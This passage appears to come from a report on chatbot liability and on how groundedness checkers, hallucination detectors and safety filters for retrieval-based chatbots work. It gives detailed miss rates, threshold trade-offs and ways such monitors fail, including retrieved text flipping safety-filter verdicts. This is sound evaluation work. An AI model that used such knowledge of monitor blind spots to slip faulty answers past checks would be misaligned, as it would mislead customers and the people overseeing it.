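Chatbots fit this division badly. A stock reply about account fees that goes to 1,000 customers needs approval, which a supervisor can easily give because the wording never changes. A reply that a language model writes for a single customer looks more like correspondence and could go out without a supervisor reading it, although it is far more likely to contain something unexpected. If 1,000 customers ask the same question and get slightly different answers, the firm could argue that it has sent 1,000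 separate letters, while a regulator could argue that it has made one statement to a large audience.

Under FINRA's guidance on its advertising rules, a chatbot's output may be correspondence or a retail communication, depending on who receives it and how many people do. In both cases, the content standards forbid a firm to omit a material fact or qualification if the omission would make the message misleading. A broker's chatbot that quoted a rule like P1 but omitted an exception like P3 could break this standard even if all its wording was approved.

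FINRA's proposed switch to risk-based supervision would remove the problem of classifying each reply, but supervisors might no longer have to read even the stock replies in advance.

### Warnings, source links and the comparison with staff

Operators often argue that users can check the answer for themselves. This argument failed for Air Canada, and the Munich court rejected it when Google made it about the overviews, according to *German ruling declares Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews*. A prominent warning might have helped Air Canada, since it bears on whether a customer's reliance is reasonable. The tribunal's decision mentions the link but no warning, so it doesn't settle whether one would have helped.

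The argument is more likely to work for the British government than for the airline that had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. GOV.UK Chat shows its sources under each answer and reminds users to check them, and the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) terms and conditions make users responsible for checking accuracy. A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. Which? explains that HMRC may be bound by its own incorrect advice only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on that advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. The repeated warnings make that hard to show, so the taxpayer will probably have to pay for the chatbot's mistake.

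It is less certain whether the warnings change what people do. In the first trial, some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The developers have since worked to make sure people see and understand the warnings, and users in the later pilots appreciated being able to check answers at the source. But the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) also reports that users saw the source pages as a sign of credibility. A link to an official page could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never opens it. The government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, also conflicts with the warnings by promising businesses "instant, reliable answers".

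Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, offered a different defence, telling *The Times* that Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". That is possible, since helpline staff also make mistakes. But the Government Digital Service's published comparison is with other AI assistants, which Chat outperformed on government questions, not with staff answering the same questions under the same standard. According to Public Sector Network's article, staff can also ask for missing details, look up a person's circumstances or pass a difficult case to a specialist. Chat can now ask a clarifying question when the wording is ambiguous, and its developers are working on handing users over to staff. The wording of the childcare question was clear, but a person who knew the scheme would have asked about other income before answering.

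## How groundedness checkers work and how much they miss

A groundedness checker compares the chatbot's answer with the retrieved passages, so it is more likely than a filter for tone or banned phrases to stop the insurer's false promise of a full refund. But in tests on one collection of chatbot answers, four checkers missed between 6% and 32% of the faulty ones. Checkers that missed fewer faulty answers also flagged more correct answers by mistake.

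### From answer to verdict

Many checkers follow some version of these five steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The insurer's sentence becomes "Premium customers may cancel at any time" and "Premium customers who cancel get a full refund".
2. Match each claim to the most relevant passages, here P2 for the first claim and P1 and P3 for the second.
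3. Score how well the passages support each claim, usually from 0 to 1.
4. Compare each score with a threshold.
5. Pass the claims above the threshold, and delete or rewrite the others or block the whole answer.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a working example from Leiden University. Fixed rules split the answer, and a search for shared words, with extra weight for rare ones, matches each claim to the source. A language model then reads the claim with the full source text and answers whether the source supports it. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible replies:

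P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

If the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.54 for the refund claim, the score would be 0.06/0.60 = 0.1. The Leiden threshold is 0.5, so the claim would fail. Nobody has adjusted the score to match a probability, so claims that score 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times out of ten.

The wording of the claims matters too. If the splitter dropped "Premium" from the second claim, P1 would seem to support it.

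Some tools combine the verdicts into one score for the whole answer. *GSAR* (2026) explains that RAGAS, for example, reports the share of claims that the passages support. The insurer's sentence would score 0.5. But if the same false promise appeared alongside nine correct claims, the answer would score 0.9 and could pass a threshold of 0.8. An insurer that wants to stop a single expensive error needs to apply a threshold to each claim separately.

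If the search misses P3, the checker doesn't receive it either, so it will accept P1 as an answer to a customer who has already made a claim.

### Ways of scoring support

An entailment model is trained only for step 3. It decides whether a text logically supports a statement, which is how LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task. A well-known example is MiniCheck, a small model trained on synthetic data. It matched the much larger GPT-4 at this task, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

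Developers can also instruct a general-purpose language model to judge whether the documents support an answer. In 2026 several companies released a cheaper alternative called decision models. These pick one of a fixed set of answers, such as "supported" or "not supported", and return a probability for each instead of writing text.

Word-level detectors work on a finer scale. LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth, labels each token of an answer as supported or not. A detector like this could flag only "for a full refund" in the insurer's sentence as unsupported.

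A much simpler check measures how closely the answer resembles the passages, but it is poorly suited to catching the insurer's kind of error. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) turned passages and answer sentences into vectors and scored each answer mainly by how many of its sentences lay close to a passage. Sound answers scored slightly higher than faulty ones when Llama 2 models wrote them, but faulty answers scored higher when GPT-4 did. One faulty GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop's keys, got the top score because it reused the passages' wording, even though it added a step they did not support.

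The GPT-4 result is shaky because the test set probably contained only about six faulty GPT-4 answers, and the result changed direction when Shen required a closer match. But the laptop example shows how such a check can fail. The insurer's false promise would probably score well too, because it uses only words from P1 and P2.

Other monitors read the writing model's internal state. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, average the model's internal activity over the most distinctive words of its answer, which gives a vector *a*. An embedding model turns the retrieved passages into another vector, and a simple linear conversion makes the two comparable. With *d* as the converted passage vector, the monitor computes the Mahalanobis distance

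D = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d)).

Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how the vectors normally vary. Its inverse gives more weight to differences in directions where the vectors usually vary little. If D is above a threshold, the monitor flags the answer. Yu and colleagues set both Σ and the threshold with 200 labelled examples.

The calculation takes less than a thousandth of a second, while GPT-4o takes about five seconds to judge an answer. On medical questions answered by Llama-3-8B, the calculation ranked a faulty answer as more suspicious than a sound one in 94.2% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 94.8%.

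These figures are for errors that are easy to detect. Yu and colleagues created the faulty cases by replacing the retrieved text with text that contradicted the answer. For example, the answer "the therapy reduces mortality" might appear with a passage reporting no effect. In a harder test, they used questions that require two articles and removed one. The monitor then ranked the pairs correctly only 82% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. The insurer's error is closer to this harder case, because P1 and P2 are relevant but do not settle the question.

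The monitor also needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not give. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) avoids this problem by having a second, open model read the finished answer and monitoring that model instead. The method ranked about 81% to 85% of pairs correctly on RAGTruth, whose errors arose naturally.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much higher a checker scores on manufactured errors than on natural ones. It used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors that the checker catches). A detector trained on answers that a model had been told to get wrong scored 99.6% on more answers of the same kind. When trained and tested on natural errors, it scored 66% to 67%, and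 none of the six methods compared reached 70%. All six scored 9 to 23 percentage points lower on source texts above 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000.

### Two commercial checkers

GauntletScore, a product of the American company Genstrata, checks claims by combining answers from several models. According to the company's founders, Hobbs and Hinson, a fast model first selects what needs checking. The system then sends closed questions about each part of the claim to models from different providers, and records every answer so that a reviewer can trace the verdict.

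A fixed rule combines the answers. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each answer. The ratio is how many times more probable that answer would be if the claim were supported than if it were not. Two favourable answers with a ratio of 4 each would give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. The rule limits how far one answer can move the result, and it counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it.

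Hobbs and Hinson tested the system on the 29,320 claims of LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines eleven human-labelled datasets. It passed 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, was 79.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. That was level with the best system on the public leaderboard.

The dataset closest to the insurer's problem pairs long news articles with summaries of several sentences. Most of the summaries are fully supported, and the unsupported ones usually have a single wrong detail. GauntletScore had the best result on the leaderboard for this dataset, but it still missed 24 of the 57 unsupported summaries. One of the models it uses missed 36 on its own.

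Combining models did not clearly beat using one strong model. GauntletScore, which combines three models, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on a sample of 2,992 claims. The strongest of the three reached 79.6% alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Genstrata has published GauntletScore's verdicts, so outsiders can verify the score, but it keeps the system and the identity of the models secret.

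Jev is a decision model from the company TypeSafe. The customer's software sends it a claim, the evidence and a list of permitted answers, and Jev returns one of the answers with its probabilities. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the same benchmark. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.3% and 73.8%, but Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason harder reduced the share of unsupported claims it passed only to 13.1%.

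Jev's probabilities would let the insurer use a stricter policy, accepting only the most confident verdicts. In Do Rosario and Atef's test of this policy, Jev decided only 35% of all claims and passed 2.1% of the unsupported claims among them. The insurer would need another way to handle the remaining 65%.

### The Leiden detector

In the Leiden system, a detector first reads each whole answer and decides whether it contains anything unsupported. The system then checks only the flagged answers claim by claim. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained the detector on RAGTruth's hand-marked answers and tested it on 2,700 others left out of the training.

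| | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 740 | 176 | 916 |
| Passed | 203 | 1,581 | 1,784 |
| Total | 943 | 1,757 | 2,700 |

The detector flagged 916 answers, of which 740 were faulty, a precision of 80.8%. It caught 740 of the 943 faulty answers, a recall of 78.5%. Before the check, 34.9% of the answers were faulty. Of the 1,784 that passed, 203 (11.4%) were faulty. The check therefore reduced a customer's risk of getting a faulty answer by about two-thirds, to about one in nine.

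The detector uses Llama 2, a model from 2023, and the results come from the best of five training runs, one of which failed completely. Another team that followed the same method could easily get a somewhat worse detector.

The second stage was much less precise. Its verifier, the newer Qwen-2.5-32B, scored every claim in the flagged answers. Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare its verdicts with human annotations for 6,921 of these claims, and the annotators had marked errors in 1,206 of them. The verifier rejected 2,584 claims, including 1,035 of those with marked errors, for a recall of 0.86. The other 1,549 claims it rejected had no marked error, so its precision was only 0.40.

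Changing the threshold did not solve this. When the verifier rejected only claims with a score below 0.1, precision rose to 0.46 and recall fell to 0.79. More than half of the claims it scored as almost certainly unsupported therefore had no marked error. The annotators may have missed some errors, and the matching of claims to markings was approximate, but neither is likely to explain all 1,549 apparent false alarms at the normal threshold.

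### When faulty answers are rare

More than a third of the answers in the Leiden test were faulty, because RAGTruth's answers come from old models. A good current chatbot should make fewer errors, and this changes what a flag means. Let *b* be the share of answers that are faulty before checking, *r* the detector's recall and *f* the share of sound answers it wrongly flags. The share of passed answers that are faulty is

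b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)],

and the share of flags that are false alarms is

(1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + br].

For the Leiden detector, *r* is 0.785 and *f* is 176/1,757, or about 0.10. If the insurer's chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 5% are faulty, the detector catches 392 of the 500 faulty answers and misses 108. It also flags about 952 of the 9,500 sound ones. About 1.2% of the answers that pass are faulty, and about 71% of the flags are false alarms. If the software blocks every flagged answer, 952 customers lose a sound answer. If staff review the flagged answers instead, they must read 1,344 to find the 392 faulty ones.

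Newer models let the insurer choose a different balance between missing faulty answers and flagging sound ones. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026) tested several on 2,675 RAGTruth answers, of which 943 were faulty, the same number as in the Leiden test. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the faulty answers but flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. Decider, a decision model from Perplexity, missed 31.5% of the faulty answers and flagged 3.2% of the sound ones. Jev missed 20.6% and flagged 14.4%.

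The table applies these rates to the insurer's 10,000 answers, again with 500 faulty ones.

| Checker | Faulty answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Share of passed answers that are faulty | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden detector | 108 | 952 | 1.2% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 30 | 2,736 | 0.4% | 85% |
| Jev | 103 | 1,368 | 1.3% | 78% |
| Decider | 158 | 304 | 1.7% | 47% |

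GPT-6 Sol would let through the fewest false promises, but it would flag almost a third of all answers. That might be acceptable if flagged questions went to staff, but much less acceptable if customers received only a refusal. Decider would disturb few customers but miss almost a third of the errors.

The three newer models have nearly the same balanced accuracy, between 82.5% and 82.7%. Liu and colleagues' best combination of decision models, in which Decider passed its least confident cases to Jev, reached 84.6%. The old Leiden detector scores 84.2%, but it had the advantage of training on other RAGTruth answers, whereas Liu and colleagues only gave the newer models instructions. An insurer with a few thousand labelled answers of its own might therefore gain as much from training a checker on those answers as from buying the newest model.

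All these calculations assume that a checker's error rates stay the same when the chatbot improves, which is probably optimistic. A better chatbot makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining errors are likely to be harder to catch, and the share of faulty answers among those that pass could be higher than the table shows.

A checker's stated confidence does not reliably identify its mistakes either. On average across five kinds of error, 69% of GPT-6 Sol's wrong judgments had a stated confidence of at least 90%.

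### Repairing flagged answers

Blocking an answer because of one bad claim also withholds its good claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues therefore compared three ways of repairing the 916 answers their detector had flagged. The first deletes every claim the verifier rejects. The second tries to replace each rejected claim with a fragment of the source, and deletes the claim if that fails. The third has a smaller model rewrite the claim, and falls back on the second method if the rewrite fails. Before accepting a replacement or a rewrite, the software checks it for names, dates and numbers that aren't in the source and runs the verifier again.

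In one example, the source reported that a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. The answer stated that she "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". Deletion removed the whole claim, including the correct part about the prison term. Replacement substituted the source's sentence, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content. The table shows the share of answers they judged faulty and the share of claims that remained.

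| | Unrepaired | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged faulty by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged faulty by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged faulty by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion left the fewest faulty answers, and rewriting kept the most content. The percentages themselves are not very reliable, because the judges also flagged most of the unrepaired answers that the human annotators had found no fault in. Qwen flagged 74% of them, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%.

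The order may also partly reflect length, since a shorter answer gives a judge less to object to. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can improve its score on such a test by deleting more. *VERITYGATE* (2026) gives an example from a related task, describing structured data. A small model wrote shorter and more cautious text without its supporting evidence than with it. The share of its claims that passed the checks rose from 19.7% to 26.1%, but the number of verified claims per text fell from 1.60 to 1.29.

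Keeping more text doesn't guarantee a better answer either. When the verifier rejected a claim that a restaurant's atmosphere was classy and casual, "with upscale and trendy elements", the replacement method inserted a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". That sentence was in the source, but it had nothing to do with the atmosphere.

The repairs also changed some clean answers. The detector wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 clean answers in the test and let the rest through untouched. Of those 176, 83.5% lost or changed at least one claim, which is about 147 answers, or 8.4% of all clean answers.

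Many of the flagged answers changed because each contained many claims. They had between eight and nine claims on average, and the verifier rejected 27% of the claims that had no marked error. If its mistakes were independent, an answer with eight sound claims would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.73⁸) of losing at least one. An insurer that ran the verifier on every answer, without first using the detector to select which ones to check, would probably alter most of its correct answers.

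Wrongly deleting part of an answer can be worse for the insurer than blocking all of it. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells a Standard customer that they can cancel within 30 days for a full refund, unless they have made a claim. If the verifier wrongly rejects the exception and the guardrail deletes it, the remaining answer promises a refund with no exception for claims. The guardrail would then have created a recombination error. It would be safer to block or rewrite the whole answer whenever a rejected statement is a condition on another one, but the software would first have to recognise the connection.

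Even with rewriting, 1,642 of the 3,014 rejected claims were deleted. Another 913 ended up with an accepted rewrite, and 459 with text from the source. Repeating the process may not help much. In the *VERITYGATE* tests, a second round of repair with Claude Sonnet raised the share of claims that passed by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance.

### Safety filters that read retrieved text

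Many chatbots also have a safety filter, which looks for harmful content but does not check whether the retrieved passages support an answer. Retrieved text can affect the filter's judgments even when the text is harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models as safety filters. Each filter judged about 54,000 answers to harmful questions twice, first seeing only the question and answer, then also seeing five Wikipedia passages that a search had returned for the question.

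The answer was identical both times, but the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average, and in 5% to 15% depending on the filter. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Telling the filters to ignore the retrieved text reduced the changes only slightly. More reasoning also reduced them only slightly in the one model where the researchers could test it.

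For the insurer, these figures are a lesson about the safety filter that runs beside the groundedness checker, since that filter could judge the question and answer without seeing the passages. They do not give an error rate for groundedness checkers, which have to read the passages and should change their verdicts when different passages support different claims.

### When writer and checker make the same mistakes

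A checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the answer. If one model reads P1 as applying to all customers, a closely related model may read it the same way and approve the false refund. Language models used as judges also tend to prefer their own writing, another known weakness that Do Rosario and Atef mention.

The Leiden results fit this concern, although the overlap is between verifier and judge, not writer and judge. Qwen-2.5-32B was both the verifier used to select claims for removal and one of the three judges of the result. By Qwen's judgments, deletion reduced the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points, compared with 26 by Llama's and 4 by Gemma's. Qwen's figure may be the highest simply because its judgments matched its earlier verdicts as verifier. But Llama's and Gemma's figures also differ greatly from each other, so using the same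 model in both roles can't explain the whole spread.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the source of a test's correct answers. A language-model judge with a few examples in its prompt scored an F1 of 93% against labels from another language-model judge, but 69% against labels from people. An insurer that uses one model to grade another could therefore greatly overestimate its checker's accuracy, because both models may miss the same errors.

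Choosing a checker from a different company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Jev and GPT-6 Astra come from different companies and work differently, yet they were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims that Do Rosario and Atef gave them. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 22. Some claims are probably hard for any model, and some of the human labels may be mistaken.

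A second checker adds little if it misses many of the same claims as the first. Of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev passed 23.2% and GPT-6 Astra passed 14.1%. Both passed 24 of them, or 12.1%, compared with the 3.3% expected if their errors were independent. Adding Jev to GPT-6 Astra would have caught four more.

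## Why checking claims one by one misses false combinations

An answer can be false even if the passages support every claim a checker extracts from it. Suppose a splitter turns the insurer's false promise into two claims, "Premium customers may cancel at any time" and "Cancelling gives a full refund", dropping "Premium" from the second. P2 supports the first claim and P1 seems to support the second, so both pass and the false answer scores 100%.

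Such scores assume that combining factual claims gives a factual text, as Chiang and Lee (2024) point out in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. The assumption is sound if each claim states exactly whom and what it is about, because passages that entail two such claims also entail the two together. It fails when the splitter has removed something that connected the claims. Some of the insurer's customers can cancel at any time, and some get a full refund when they cancel, but these may be different customers. In symbols, ∃x A(x) and ∃x B(x) do not imply ∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x)). A splitter can also lose the order of two events, or the word "because" between them.

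### Biographies that mix several people

FActScore, a widely used measure of accuracy in long texts, depends on this assumption. It splits a text *y* into a set *A* of atomic claims and reports the share that a knowledge source *C* supports:

FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[C supports a],

where the sum runs over every claim *a* in *A*, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

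Chiang and Lee tested this with 500 randomly picked names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, a search returned five 100-word passages, and a model wrote a biography using only those passages. The prompt included the page titles, with labels such as "(Swimmer)", so the models could have told the people apart.

In a paragraph about Dick Hanley, Llama 2 13B wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a figure from American football with the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph when each is checked separately, so its FActScore is 100%. Another paragraph described John Hemming, a historian and explorer of the Amazon, but gave him one namesake's school and another's physics degree, and it also scored 100%. Checking whether the cited passages support each sentence can miss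 the same kind of error.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, sorts the claims into groups *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on. Two claims belong to the same group if a reader with no other knowledge might think they concern the same person. The method then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the group only against that person's page, *C*ᵢ:

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) · Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a],

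where the inner sum runs over the claims in group *A*ᵢ. The Hemming paragraph drops from 100% to 71%.

Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways. The table also shows how many people the average biography appears to describe and how many it actually draws on.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the text drew on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
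| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Tulu scored about 9 points lower on the new measure than on FActScore, and Llama scored 16 points lower, which put Tulu ahead. Llama had done better on FActScore because it copied more sentences straight from the passages. An insurer that chose a model by FActScore could therefore end up with the one more likely to mix up its plans.

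D-FActScore is hard to automate. When GPT-3.5 grouped the claims and ChatGPT checked them, the measured gap for Llama was 9 points instead of 16, so the automatic version found only about half of the problem. The method also deals only with mistaken identity, so it misses false causal links between true facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

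### True events in a false order

Changing the order of true statements can also suggest a false cause. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a woman who leaves a violent man and later goes out with someone else. If the text mentions the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

The MontageLie test set contains 1,303 cases based on summaries of books and television scripts. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, software shuffled them, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new text presenting them as happening in the new order. Each summary has four false versions. In the easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of all pairs of events are in the wrong order, and in the hardest, only 5% to 15% are. Human reviewers checked 200 of the false texts and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

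Zheng and colleagues measured checkers by AUC, the chance that a checker scores an accurate text above a false one. Guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, about the same as guessing. The best existing checker, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at once, reached 64.2%.

They also propose a remedy, DoveScore, which separates events from descriptive facts that have no place in time. A language model checks each fact against the source, then puts the supported events in order twice, once as the source has them and once as the text does. The score is

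DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D.

S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the share of descriptive facts that it supports, and α is the share of all facts that are events. S_EO is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

Suppose the insurer's chatbot summarises the case of a customer who cancelled, received a refund and then made a claim. If the summary puts the claim first, the refund appears to break P3. All three events happened, so FActScore is 100%. But two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so S_EO is 1/3 and DoveScore is 33%.

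| AUC on MontageLie | Easiest | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

DoveScore is far better than FActScore, but only one point better than giving the same model the whole text, and slightly worse on the hardest cases. It would not help with the Premium refund either, because both halves of that promise are descriptive facts. That makes α 0, so the score is still 100% if both halves pass.

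### Newer models still mix things up

These experiments used models that are now old, but Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, found the same kind of mistake in more recent ones. They studied shopping and customer-service agents, which are language models that look things up over several steps before they answer. They looked for claims about an agent's chosen item that were not supported by the information on that item. Sometimes the agent had taken the fact from another item, presented something the user asked for as a feature of the item, or contradicted the item's details.

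Gemma 4 31B, the newest of the four models, made at least one such claim in 42% of 2,000 shopping sessions. The share was 46% among sessions in which it completed the task correctly, so it could choose the right product and still describe it incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues had selected sessions involving several products, and rates elsewhere could be much lower. In a retail customer-service test, Gemma's rate was 0.4%.

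Most of Gemma's errors in the shopping sessions were false claims that the product had a feature the user wanted. This may be the closest published parallel to the insurer's case, where a Premium customer asks about getting money back and the chatbot describes a refund as part of the plan.

Zhu and colleagues then tested checkers on 274 shopping claims, of which 156 were misattributed. FActScore had an AUC of 58.2%. At the setting they report, it flagged 98 of the misattributed claims but also about 67 of the 118 correct ones.

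### Accurate answers that mislead

An answer can also mislead when the text as a whole neither states nor clearly implies anything false, because readers draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to mention. Suppose the Premium customer asks whether they will get any money back if they cancel, and the chatbot replies, "You can cancel at any time." P2 fully supports this reply, but many people would take it to mean yes.

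Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that this is a serious problem in medicine. They put 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and to Perplexity, an AI search engine, including some about 13 diagnoses that much of the medical literature disputes. Both systems always mentioned the dispute when the query was just the name of the condition, but when it asked for symptoms, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of responses and Perplexity in 69%. A list of symptoms can match its sources perfectly and still leave a patient believing that the diagnosis is well established.

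Other queries asked about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's responses and 5% of Perplexity's included any figures on how common the complications were. Asking why a procedure was safe led to largely different sources than asking why it was dangerous. On average, only 16% of the pages Google cited for either question were cited for both.

In one case, a response to a question about double mastectomy said that many people choose the operation for personal reasons, including wanting to keep the cancer from coming back. The source gave this reason, but it also made clear that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain mutations. A checker that compared the response's sentence with the source would pass it.

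Not all of Wong and colleagues' examples are literally accurate. Google's answer to whether antibiotics cause colon cancer began with "yes" and said they can slightly increase the risk. The antibiotic studies had found only an association, so a strict checker should reject that sentence. Wong and colleagues measured what the responses contained, mostly with GPT-4o as the judge, and did not ask patients what they had understood. Their study is good evidence that the systems left out important context in early 2025, but weaker evidence of how many people they misled.

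Wong and colleagues also consider the objection that a system should answer what people ask, and that unrequested warnings are patronising and clutter the answer. They reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, and that a narrow answer reinforces it. The objection is stronger for an insurer with forty exclusions than for one whose only exclusion is P3. Including P3 in every answer about refunds adds only one sentence, but listing all forty exclusions each time would make the relevant one hard to find.

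### Checking the whole answer at once

Giving a model the complete answer and all the passages avoids the splitting problem, because "Premium" and "full refund" stay in the same sentence. On MontageLie, this clearly outperformed FActScore when both used the same model. But in a long answer, the model can miss one error among correct material, which *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives as a reason for splitting. A single verdict also doesn't locate the error, so the guardrail can't remove only the faulty part.

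Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well whole-text judges detect different kinds of error in medical notes. They paired clean notes, based on consultation transcripts, with copies containing one error. The error was an added or altered statement in 202 pairs and an omission in 293. A model from OpenAI's GPT family judged the notes in eight ways, which differed in instructions, verdict format and number of repeats.

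The judges ranked the clean note above the flawed one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would score 50%. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the note was both accurate and complete did not solve this, because the judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the perfect ones. These judges ran without extended reasoning. A second model family did somewhat better but was still much weaker on omissions.

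These figures do not measure how often a current judge would detect the false Premium refund promise, because the added and altered statements were not specifically false combinations. They do suggest that the judge would be more likely to detect that promise than a missing P3.

Fox and colleagues got better results by first listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each appeared in the note. One version, which made separate calls for each stage, detected 24.6% of the omissions and flagged 2.7% of clean notes. Another, which did everything in one call with extended reasoning, detected 36.9% and flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. The list has to be selective, because no real note contains everything in the conversation. A cruder version that checked about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. A chatbot's answer leaves out even more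 than a note does, so the insurer would need a short list of facts that a refund answer must include.

Asking a judge directly whether a text would mislead people is also unreliable. *FACTWASH* (2026) tried this on notes that AI systems save for later use, where a rumour can end up stated as fact. The judge raised almost no false alarms but missed 14 of the 20 notes that a human had marked as misleading. Its explanations show that it often passed a note because the core fact was still there. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 5, did better but still missed some. By the same reasoning, a judge could pass the mastectomy answer because patients do give that reason.

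### Claims that keep their context

A checker can also keep splitting answers but leave more information in each claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts a model to list the relationships in a sentence, including causes, conditions, times and comparisons, before splitting it into claims that make sense on their own. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) preserves negations, quantities and time limits when it splits an answer, and flags the answer if any claim is unsupported. With either method, the insurer's second claim should be "Premium customers who cancel get a full refund", which P1 does not support. A claim that kept the word "because" would also expose the invented link between Mount Fuji and Tokyo's population.

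The result depends on how much of the answer the splitter reads. The *Retromorphic Testing* method splits each sentence separately. If the chatbot wrote "Premium customers may cancel at any time. Cancelling brings a full refund", the second sentence would have no pronoun to show that something was missing, and it could pass against P1. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two methods that use the wider context. SAFE revises vague claims in a separate step, which requires extra processing. VeriScore avoids this step by reading the neighbouring sentences while it extracts the claims.

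A model that rewrites claims to add context can make mistakes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a small Llama model automatically restored missing causes, times and comparisons and added background information. Such a model might attach "Premium" to a correct statement about Standard, and the checker would then block a good answer. It might also correct the chatbot's error by writing "Standard customers who cancel get a full refund", and the checker would then approve a sentence the customer never saw. To avoid silent corrections, *Decomposed Entailment* has its splitter copy claims word for word, but a splitter that only copies can't restore a missing "Premium".

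### Matching names and figures

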